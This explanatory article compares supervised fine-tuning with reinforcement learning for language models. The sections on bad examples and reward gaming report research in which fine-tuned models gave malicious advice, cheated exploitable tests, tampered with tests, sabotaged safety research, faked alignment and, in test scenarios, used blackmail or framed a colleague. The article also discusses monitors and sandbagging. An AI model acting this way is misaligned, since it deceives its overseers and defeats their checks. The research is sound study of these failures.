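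Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that penalising drift from an imitative starting model may not restrain an advanced agent. A developer might use such a penalty in the hope of making RL as safe as imitation. The penalty could fail if, for example, the starting model is unsure what people would do in an unfamiliar situation and gives a harmful trick a probability of 1 in 1,000. Always using the trick then adds log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the KL divergence. With a penalty weight β of 0.5, the penalty is about 3.5 points, so the agent still gains by using the trick if it raises the score by more than that.

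### What avoiding RL could cost

Giving up RL could also make a system more dangerous. In another online discussion, one researcher argued that a developer who avoids RL might need a much smarter model to get equally useful results. If much of the danger comes from how smart a model is, this could cancel the safety benefit of avoiding RL.

How much a developer gives up by avoiding RL seems to depend on how good the demonstrations are. In the Reddit experiment, people preferred an RL model's summaries to those of an SFT model ten times as large, so a model imitating hasty summaries would have had to be far larger to match RL, if it could have matched RL at all. In the fiction study, however, fine-tuning GPT-4o on celebrated authors' books produced better prose than prompting did, without a larger model. A developer with excellent jokes to train on may likewise give up little or nothing by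 avoiding RL.

The same researcher thinks the kind of RL matters more than the amount. The most worrying kinds reward outcomes in ways that teach a model to exploit the reward process, or to use strategies that people don't understand. Human feedback on a whole answer is a smaller concern, though it can teach a model to flatter people or when to lie. Useful work requires some potentially dangerous abilities, such as acting competently over many steps, so a developer who avoids RL has to teach them some other way.

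Another participant attributed the difference to how much freedom the reward leaves. A simulated robot rewarded only for reaching a distant place might exploit an error in the physics simulation to launch itself there. If it has to match recordings of someone walking, it will probably walk. RL can use either kind of reward, and some versions of RL give the same updates as supervised training. A reward for a joke's overall score is somewhere in between, because the model can write anything but the judge reads the whole joke.

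### What bad examples teach

Experiments on bad training data show that imitation has its own dangers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this did not happen when the code was secure, or when the prompts presented the insecure code as educational. So what the model learned depended on the context as well as the code.

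In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and showed that training on bad advice also causes it. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested it on 44 questions unrelated to the training. One model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and curators are more likely to miss them.

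They also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by RL with graders that rewarded wrong answers. The table summarises their main results:

| Training | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| SFT on correct advice or secure code | No broad misalignment |
| SFT on wrong advice or insecure code | Broad misalignment |
| RL with a grader that rewards wrong answers | Broad misalignment |
| SFT on human-written answers, good or bad | Less than 1% misaligned, if the model stays coherent |
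| RL that teaches cheating on real coding tasks | 0% on the main test, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |

Bad demonstrations and bad rewards therefore both caused the problem, even though a reward carries far less information than a written answer. The problem was sometimes visible in the RL models' reasoning traces, some of which mentioned a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". A monitor could have noticed these mentions in text, but not if the models had reasoned in vectors.

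A small share of bad data may be enough to misalign a model. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the training answers were wrong for subtly wrong health advice, and three quarters for code. When only 5 per cent were wrong, the misalignment score was still zero, but an internal feature that the researchers linked to toxic characters had already become more active. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After the insecure-code training, 120 examples of secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut them to 0.5 per cent.

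The results on human-written data are the most relevant to imitating comedians. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on even good human answers made it slightly incoherent after 5 to 10 steps, and some of its garbled answers counted as misaligned. A model trained on harmless Python functions gave misaligned answers 2 per cent of the time and incoherent answers 8 per cent of the time. When asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, it suggested urinating there every morning "to assert dominance".

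Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, caused by training on text unlike the model's own. Both problems shrank when GPT-4o lightly rewrote the human answers, often almost imperceptibly. Training on known-good answers can therefore cause some bad behaviour even when the answers contain none, and a developer should check for it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also found that human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but model-written questions and answers based on the same content did. A few weak jokes written by people are therefore probably less dangerous than a batch of subtly wrong answers from a model. Wang and colleagues caution that more clearly malicious human writing could still cause emergent misalignment.

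### What gaming a reward teaches

Training against a flawed grader can cause similar harm even if nobody intends to reward bad behaviour. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models trained by RL on coding tasks with exploitable tests learned to cheat, and then misbehaved more widely. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that the models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. The most reliable remedy was to tell the models during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The models still cheated, but they did not go on to misbehave more widely.

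Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end of training, which took only 24 steps.

They then measured misalignment in simulated conversations and two longer scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system. In the other, it could frame a colleague to gain more influence. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the cheating models' scores rose to between 0.25 and 0.36. Scores didn't rise for models trained on a version of the tasks without the loopholes, and models that had permission to cheat scored about the same as models that never learned to. But another group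 found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models it tested, so developers can't rely on it yet.

With permission, as with educational code, the context made the behaviour acceptable, and the model learned the same narrow behaviour but did less harm elsewhere. This suggests that, in both SFT and RL, the wider harm comes partly from what the training implies about the model's character.

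Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance by fine-tuning the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, the model described cheating favorably and defended this view in debates. But when it learned to cheat during RL, its misalignment score rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. The fine-tuning changed what the model said but didn't have the intended effect on what it later learned, which supports the commenters who warned that good outputs don't guarantee a good process.

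All of this cheating was blatant and took place on programming tasks. A model that flatters a judge of jokes is also exploiting its grader, but we don't know whether that leads to sabotage or deception elsewhere. OpenAI's milder result on real coding tasks suggests that the damage can vary a lot.

### When the answers really are good

In these experiments, neither SFT on correct advice nor RL on programming tasks without loopholes caused emergent misalignment. Imitation has the advantage that people can read 1,000 known-good answers before training starts, and the answers don't change. A grader has to judge perhaps 100,000 answers that nobody has seen yet, while training pushes the model towards answers the grader wrongly rewards. The advantage shrinks as the training set grows or if curators can't recognise subtle errors.

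The advantage may also disappear if RL follows. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) gave models number puzzles that they could either solve or pass by tampering with the tests. The models learned to tamper from SFT on another model's answers, even when only 1 per cent of those answers contained tampering. Later RL made tampering more common and spread it to other kinds of task.

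## Methods that use both, and how to choose

Several methods lie between copying a fixed set of jokes and running RL on 100,000 rollouts. They differ mainly in how often the model writes its own answers during training and in how those answers are judged.

### SFT on selected answers as a form of RL

*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that SFT on selected answers maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. The result covers a reward of 1 for a good answer and 0 for anything else, so the average reward is the model's chance of writing a good answer.

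Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, set out the steps. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the original source of the answers writes y, p(y) the probability that the model writes it, and c the share of the source's answers that curators accepted. If the source could have written anything the model writes, the model's chance of a good answer is c times the average of p(y)/p₀(y) over the accepted answers. A positive number u is never smaller than 1 + log u, so

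chance of a good answer ≥ c × (1 + average of log p(y) − average of log p₀(y))

where the averages are over the accepted answers. Training can change only the average of log p(y), which is the SFT loss with its sign reversed.

Suppose the source tells a good joke about queues 20 per cent of the time, a good joke about luggage 10 per cent of the time, and a bad joke otherwise, so c is 0.3. If a model behaves exactly like the source, its chance of a good joke and the bound are both 0.3. After perfect SFT on the accepted jokes, the model tells the queue joke two thirds of the time and the luggage joke one third. Its chance of a good joke is now 1, but the bound is only 0.66. A model that tells the queue joke 99 per cent of the time and the luggage joke 1 per cent also has a chance of 1, but its bound is 0.39. RL without a drift penalty scores these two models equally, whereas SFT scores the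 first higher because it keeps the source's original mix of good jokes.

The bound helps explain why SFT on well-chosen answers often works. But it gets looser as the model moves away from the source, so it doesn't show that SFT does as well as RL.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by multiplying each answer's loss by p(y)/p₀(y), so answers that have become more likely get more weight. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which compares their method with its own, keeps these weights between 0.2 and 1.8. Zhu and colleagues tried several such methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 10,000 medical training examples. The model's average score on three multiple-choice tests was 31.4 per cent before training, 33.4 after SFT and 36.3 after the reweighted version. It was 32.5 after GRPO and 42.3 after DAPO, a later variant of GRPO.

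Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered the same average to 29.2. Zhu and colleagues argue that the method concentrates on a shrinking set of answers to which the model already gives high probability. When they added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the average rose to 42.0, close to the best RL result, and they put the cost at 3 per cent of full RL. The average comes from exams with right answers, so such weights might still weaken punchlines.

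### Sampling, filtering and repeating

Another option is for the model to write several answers to each prompt, for a curator or reward model to keep the good ones, and for the developer to fine-tune the model on those and start again. The loss is the SFT loss throughout, but the procedure approaches RL as the rounds add up. If each round fits its data perfectly, then after k rounds

new probability ∝ old probability × (chance of passing the filter)ᵏ

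This has the same form as the ideal result of RL with a drift penalty, if the score is the logarithm of the chance of passing and the penalty strength β is 1/k. Suppose two jokes start out equally likely, and the curator accepts one 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. The first joke's share is 67 per cent after one round and 89 per cent after three. Each extra round has the same effect as weakening the penalty, so repeated filtering, like RL, can amplify a curator's mistakes and reduce variety.

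Filtering and RL still differ in practice because RL also learns from the bad answers that filtering discards. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that a model trained without bad examples stays closer to the answers it trained on, which limits how much it can improve before it has to generate new answers. *Agent Q* (2024) reported that filtering methods tended to do worse than standard RL on text, particularly on reasoning.

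A newer result suggests that the amount of data explains much of that gap. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, a 2026 conference paper, found that SFT carried over to new problems as well as RL did when both used the same total number of rollouts. With a careful mix of sources for the training answers, SFT did better than RL. The paper attributes this to rare solution methods, which appear only in larger sets. The tasks were exactly graded, but the amount of data probably matters for stories too, so a developer who compares RL on 100,000 rollouts with SFT on 1,000 answers is partly measuring the effect of more data.

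### Rewarding similarity to a good answer

A developer who has known-good answers but no grader can also build a reward from them. The methods for training reasoning traces reward a trace according to how probable it makes the known-good answer. Other methods score the model's own answer by comparing it with the expert's.

*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) rewards a model for writing answers close in meaning to a known-good answer. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and an embedding model turns each of them, and the known-good answer, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reward for each answer is the cosine similarity between its list and that of the known-good answer, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. RL then proceeds as usual. The training data are the same as for SFT, here 100,000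 prompts with answers from each of two collections, Tulu and Infinity.

The table shows results on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares each answer with a standard one. The figures are win rates in per cent, adjusted for length, with the larger of two embedding models supplying the reward:

| Starting model and data | SFT | RL on similarity | SFT, then RL on similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Tulu | 4.1 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
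| Qwen 7B, Tulu | 8.3 | 14.2 | 17.5 |
| Qwen 32B, Tulu | 14.1 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama 8B, Infinity | 14.9 | 10.8 | 30.5 |
| Qwen 7B, Infinity | 21.0 | 30.4 | 31.9 |
| Qwen 32B, Infinity | 37.1 | 42.2 | 46.5 |

RL on similarity beat SFT in five of the six cases, and combining the two was best in all six. With the smaller embedding model, SFT also beat RL for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on Infinity, by 37.1 to 35.9. Since nobody added new human judgements, the gain must come from how the training used the answers. One likely reason is that a good paraphrase can score well on similarity, whereas the SFT loss depends on the exact words.

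The reward has weaknesses on creative work. An embedding mostly captures what a text is about, so if the comedian's joke was about queues, a dull remark about boarding queues may score higher than an excellent joke about luggage. When a prompt has many different good answers, the reward is highest for answers near their average, so training favours safe, typical answers. The smaller embedding model also reads only the first 512 tokens, so the reward would not penalise a long story that became incoherent after that. Wang and colleagues subtract a point for long repeated passages, although training was stable without this penalty.

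### Checking for points taken from a good answer

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different Jiang from the survey's author) turns each known-good answer into checks that a program can run. GPT-4o-mini lists the key points an answer must cover, then picks keywords for each point from the known-good answer, amounting to about 15 per cent of that answer's text. It also writes small programs that test style, such as length and formatting. During RL, the reward is the average of a content score and a style score, and no judge model is needed.

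For each key point, the content score is

score = length of the longest run of keywords in the right order ÷ length of the longer keyword list

The run can skip keywords. Suppose a good answer on recovering a rental deposit uses the keywords "deposit, scheme, letter, court" in that order. An answer that uses "scheme, deposit, court" has at most two in the right order, so it scores 2/4, or 0.5. An answer that repeats the whole list three times scores 4/12, or 0.33, because the score is divided by the length of the longer list.

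That denominator matters. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the formula with the plain share of keywords present, the model learned to write very long answers that were likely to mention everything. Its average on five benchmarks of open-ended requests fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The full method did better than SFT on the same 10,000 prompts:

| Training | Prompts | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
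| SFT | 10,000 | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| SFT | 100,000 | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| RL with a reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RL with a judge model and rubrics | 10,000 | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| RL with checks from known-good answers | 10,000 | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Jiang and colleagues say the method "substantially outperforms" SFT trained on ten times more data, but the margins are only 0.6 and 1.3 points. The method also used three known-good answers per prompt. With only one, the smaller model scored 30.7, almost the same as SFT on the larger dataset. The method's lead of 3.5 to 4.4 points over SFT on the same prompts is more convincing. Extracting the checks is also cheap, as preparing the data cost $21.36 in fees. Scoring added under 1 per cent to training time, compared with about 8 per cent for a reward model.

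On training prompts, the SFT model's answers shared more wording with the known-good answers than the checked model's did, but on new prompts the checked model's answers were slightly closer in both wording and meaning. This difference may explain why the checks help.

Keyword checks suit tasks where good answers have a lot in common, such as advice about a deposit. They don't measure whether the answer is true. "There is no need to send a letter" counts as mentioning the letter, so a model could cover every point and get several wrong. They suit jokes poorly because a brilliant joke with a new premise contains none of the comedian's keywords. Dropping the content score and keeping only the style checks also worked poorly, averaging just 18.1.

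### Learning to tell the model from the expert

The reward can also come from a critic that the developer trains to tell the expert's answers from the model's. RL then rewards the model for answers that the critic attributes to the expert, and the developer alternates between training the critic and training the model. Researchers in robotics have long used this approach, called adversarial imitation.

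Once the critic is as good as possible, the probability it gives that an answer came from the expert is p(expert) ÷ (p(expert) + p(model)), where each p is the probability that the expert or the model writes that answer. Suppose a comedian tells a queue joke 60 per cent of the time and a luggage joke 40 per cent, while the model tells them 90 and 10 per cent of the time. The critic gives the queue joke 0.4 and the luggage joke 0.8, so the model can raise its score by telling the luggage joke more often. When the model's mix matches the comedian's, both jokes get 0.5 and the model can't raise its score by changing the mix. Training against a good critic therefore preserves variety, whereas a fixed grader with a slight preference for one joke would push the model towards that joke. But the critic only rewards matching the expert, so this method, like imitation, is limited to the expert's level.

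In practice, a critic will use whatever clue most easily separates the expert answers from the model's. If the comedians use curly quotation marks and the model doesn't, the critic can tell them apart without learning anything about humour, and the model will learn to write curly quotation marks. With only 1,000 expert answers, the critic may also memorise them and reject every new joke, however good. Before training, a developer can remove such surface differences and check that the critic recognises expert answers it wasn't trained on.

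An older, simpler method omits the critic and uses DPO to raise the probability of the expert's answer relative to the model's own drafts. Swamy and colleagues' proof gives little reason to expect this to work much better than SFT.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) avoids the separate critic in another way. It proves that SFT is a special case of inverse RL, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. The paper therefore extracts a reward from the fine-tuned model itself, by comparing each token's probability under that model with a baseline. Each token gets its own reward, so the feedback is more detailed than one score per joke. But the fine-tuned model has learned the demonstrators' habits of style as well as their skill, and this reward will reinforce both.

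In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the penalty is ln(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3. The student still learns by imitation, but because it trains on its own text, it gets corrections in the situations its mistakes create. Human comedians can't be the teacher because nobody can measure the probability they would give each token. A large model fine-tuned on their jokes could teach a smaller one, provided that it is good at jokes itself and its probabilities remain sensible on the student's weak drafts.

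### Why SFT usually comes first

Developers usually run SFT before RL because RL needs some good rollouts to reinforce. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, calls this first stage a "cold start". If a model writes an acceptable answer 1 per cent of the time, only 8 per cent of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one. If SFT raises the rate to 20 per cent, the share of groups that do rises to 83 per cent.

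In the similarity experiments, RL improved instruction-following only after SFT had taught the skill. The untrained Llama model scored 18 per cent on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions about things like format. SFT on Tulu raised this to 58, while RL on similarity alone lowered it to 14. Running RL after SFT raised it to 66.

SFT also lowered the model's performance on a broad exam, and RL didn't restore it. On that exam, MMLU, the same Llama model scored 65 per cent before either stage, 57 after SFT and 58 after both. RL alone left the score at 65. A developer who plans to run RL after SFT should still check for lost skills during SFT, and may want a shorter SFT stage that teaches little beyond the format.

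The stages can also overlap. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues describe a method that gives the model the first part of an expert's answer and lets it write the rest. The method applies the SFT loss to the expert's part and RL to the model's. For jokes, the comedian would supply the set-up and the model would try punchlines. Another method switches between the two during training, using SFT when the model does badly on a problem and RL when it does well. Evidence for these hybrids comes mostly from mathematics and other tasks that can be graded exactly.

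Fine-tuning can also come after reinforcement learning. In the reward-chain experiments, a fresh 3-billion-parameter model averaged 29.2 when fine-tuned on the RL-trained model's answers, compared with 26.7 when fine-tuned on the original known-good answers. Jiang and colleagues think it helps that the RL-trained model's answers are closer to what the fresh model would have written before fine-tuning.

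Combining SFT and RL may matter most when supervision is poor. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 conference paper, found that with weak supervisors, SFT followed by RL worked but neither method was reliable alone.

### A worked choice

Imagine a housing charity that wants a model to draft replies to tenants. It has 1,000 replies written by its advisers and 40 hours of one senior adviser's time. All the figures that follow are illustrative. Before training anything, the charity should ask four questions about the task:

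- Did the advisers write from information that the model will also have? Some replies refer to a phone call, and the charity removes or rewrites those so that the model doesn't learn to invent facts.
- Is a reply as good as a competent adviser's good enough? Here it is, so the ceiling on imitation isn't a reason to use RL.
- How much can a program check? It can check that a reply names the right form and deadline, which is useful but a small part of good advice.
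- Is judging quicker than writing? A reply takes 30 minutes to write and a pair takes 3 minutes to compare, so 40 hours would buy 80 new replies or 800 comparisons.

Even 800 comparisons fall well short of the 2,000 or so that Gao and colleagues found a reward model needs. If the charity needs a grader, it should start with a judge model and a rubric, and use the adviser's comparisons to test the judge.

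The first thing to try is SFT on 900 replies, with the other 100 held out by topic. The charity should also write a careful prompt for the untrained model, because prompting may turn out to be enough. The adviser's time could go as follows:

| Task | Hours | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Read 120 training replies | 6 | Find errors before the model copies them |
| Compare 100 pairs, fine-tuned against prompted model | 5 | See whether SFT helped |
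| Compare 100 pairs, fine-tuned model against held-out human replies | 5 | See how far the model is from an adviser |
| Compare 200 pairs, the judge's choice against a random draft | 10 | See whether a grader could help |
| Keep in reserve | 14 | Depends on the results |

In each comparison, the adviser sees the two replies in random order, without knowing their sources, and has to pick one. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If the fine-tuned model loses to the prompted one, the charity should check the training replies for faults before considering a grader. If the fine-tuned model beats the prompted one and wins about half its comparisons with human replies, the charity can stop there and spend the remaining hours checking drafts for false statements.

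Suppose instead that the fine-tuned model wins 70 of 100 comparisons with the prompted model but only 30 of 100 with the human replies. SFT has helped, but the model could still improve. The next step then depends on the last comparison, in which the fine-tuned model writes 12 drafts for each of 200 new enquiries and the judge model picks the best. The adviser compares that draft with a random one of the other 11.

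If the adviser prefers the judge's choice in at least 115 of the 200 pairs, the charity has a good reason to add the grader. A judge that chose at random would do that well only about one time in 50. The cheapest next step is to fine-tune the model on the judge's choices, which is one round of filtering. The charity can use 7 of its reserved hours to compare 140 pairs from the new model and the old one. If the new model wins at least 83, the charity can try RL with the same judge and use the last 7 hours to compare 140 pairs from the RL model and the filtered one. It should also track length and false claims throughout, since the judge and the adviser may both overrate long replies.

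If the adviser prefers the judge's choice in only 104 of the 200 pairs, RL against that judge would probably waste money. The charity would do better to have the adviser use the 14 hours to write 28 replies on the topics where the model's replies lost most clearly to those of human advisers, then fine-tune again.
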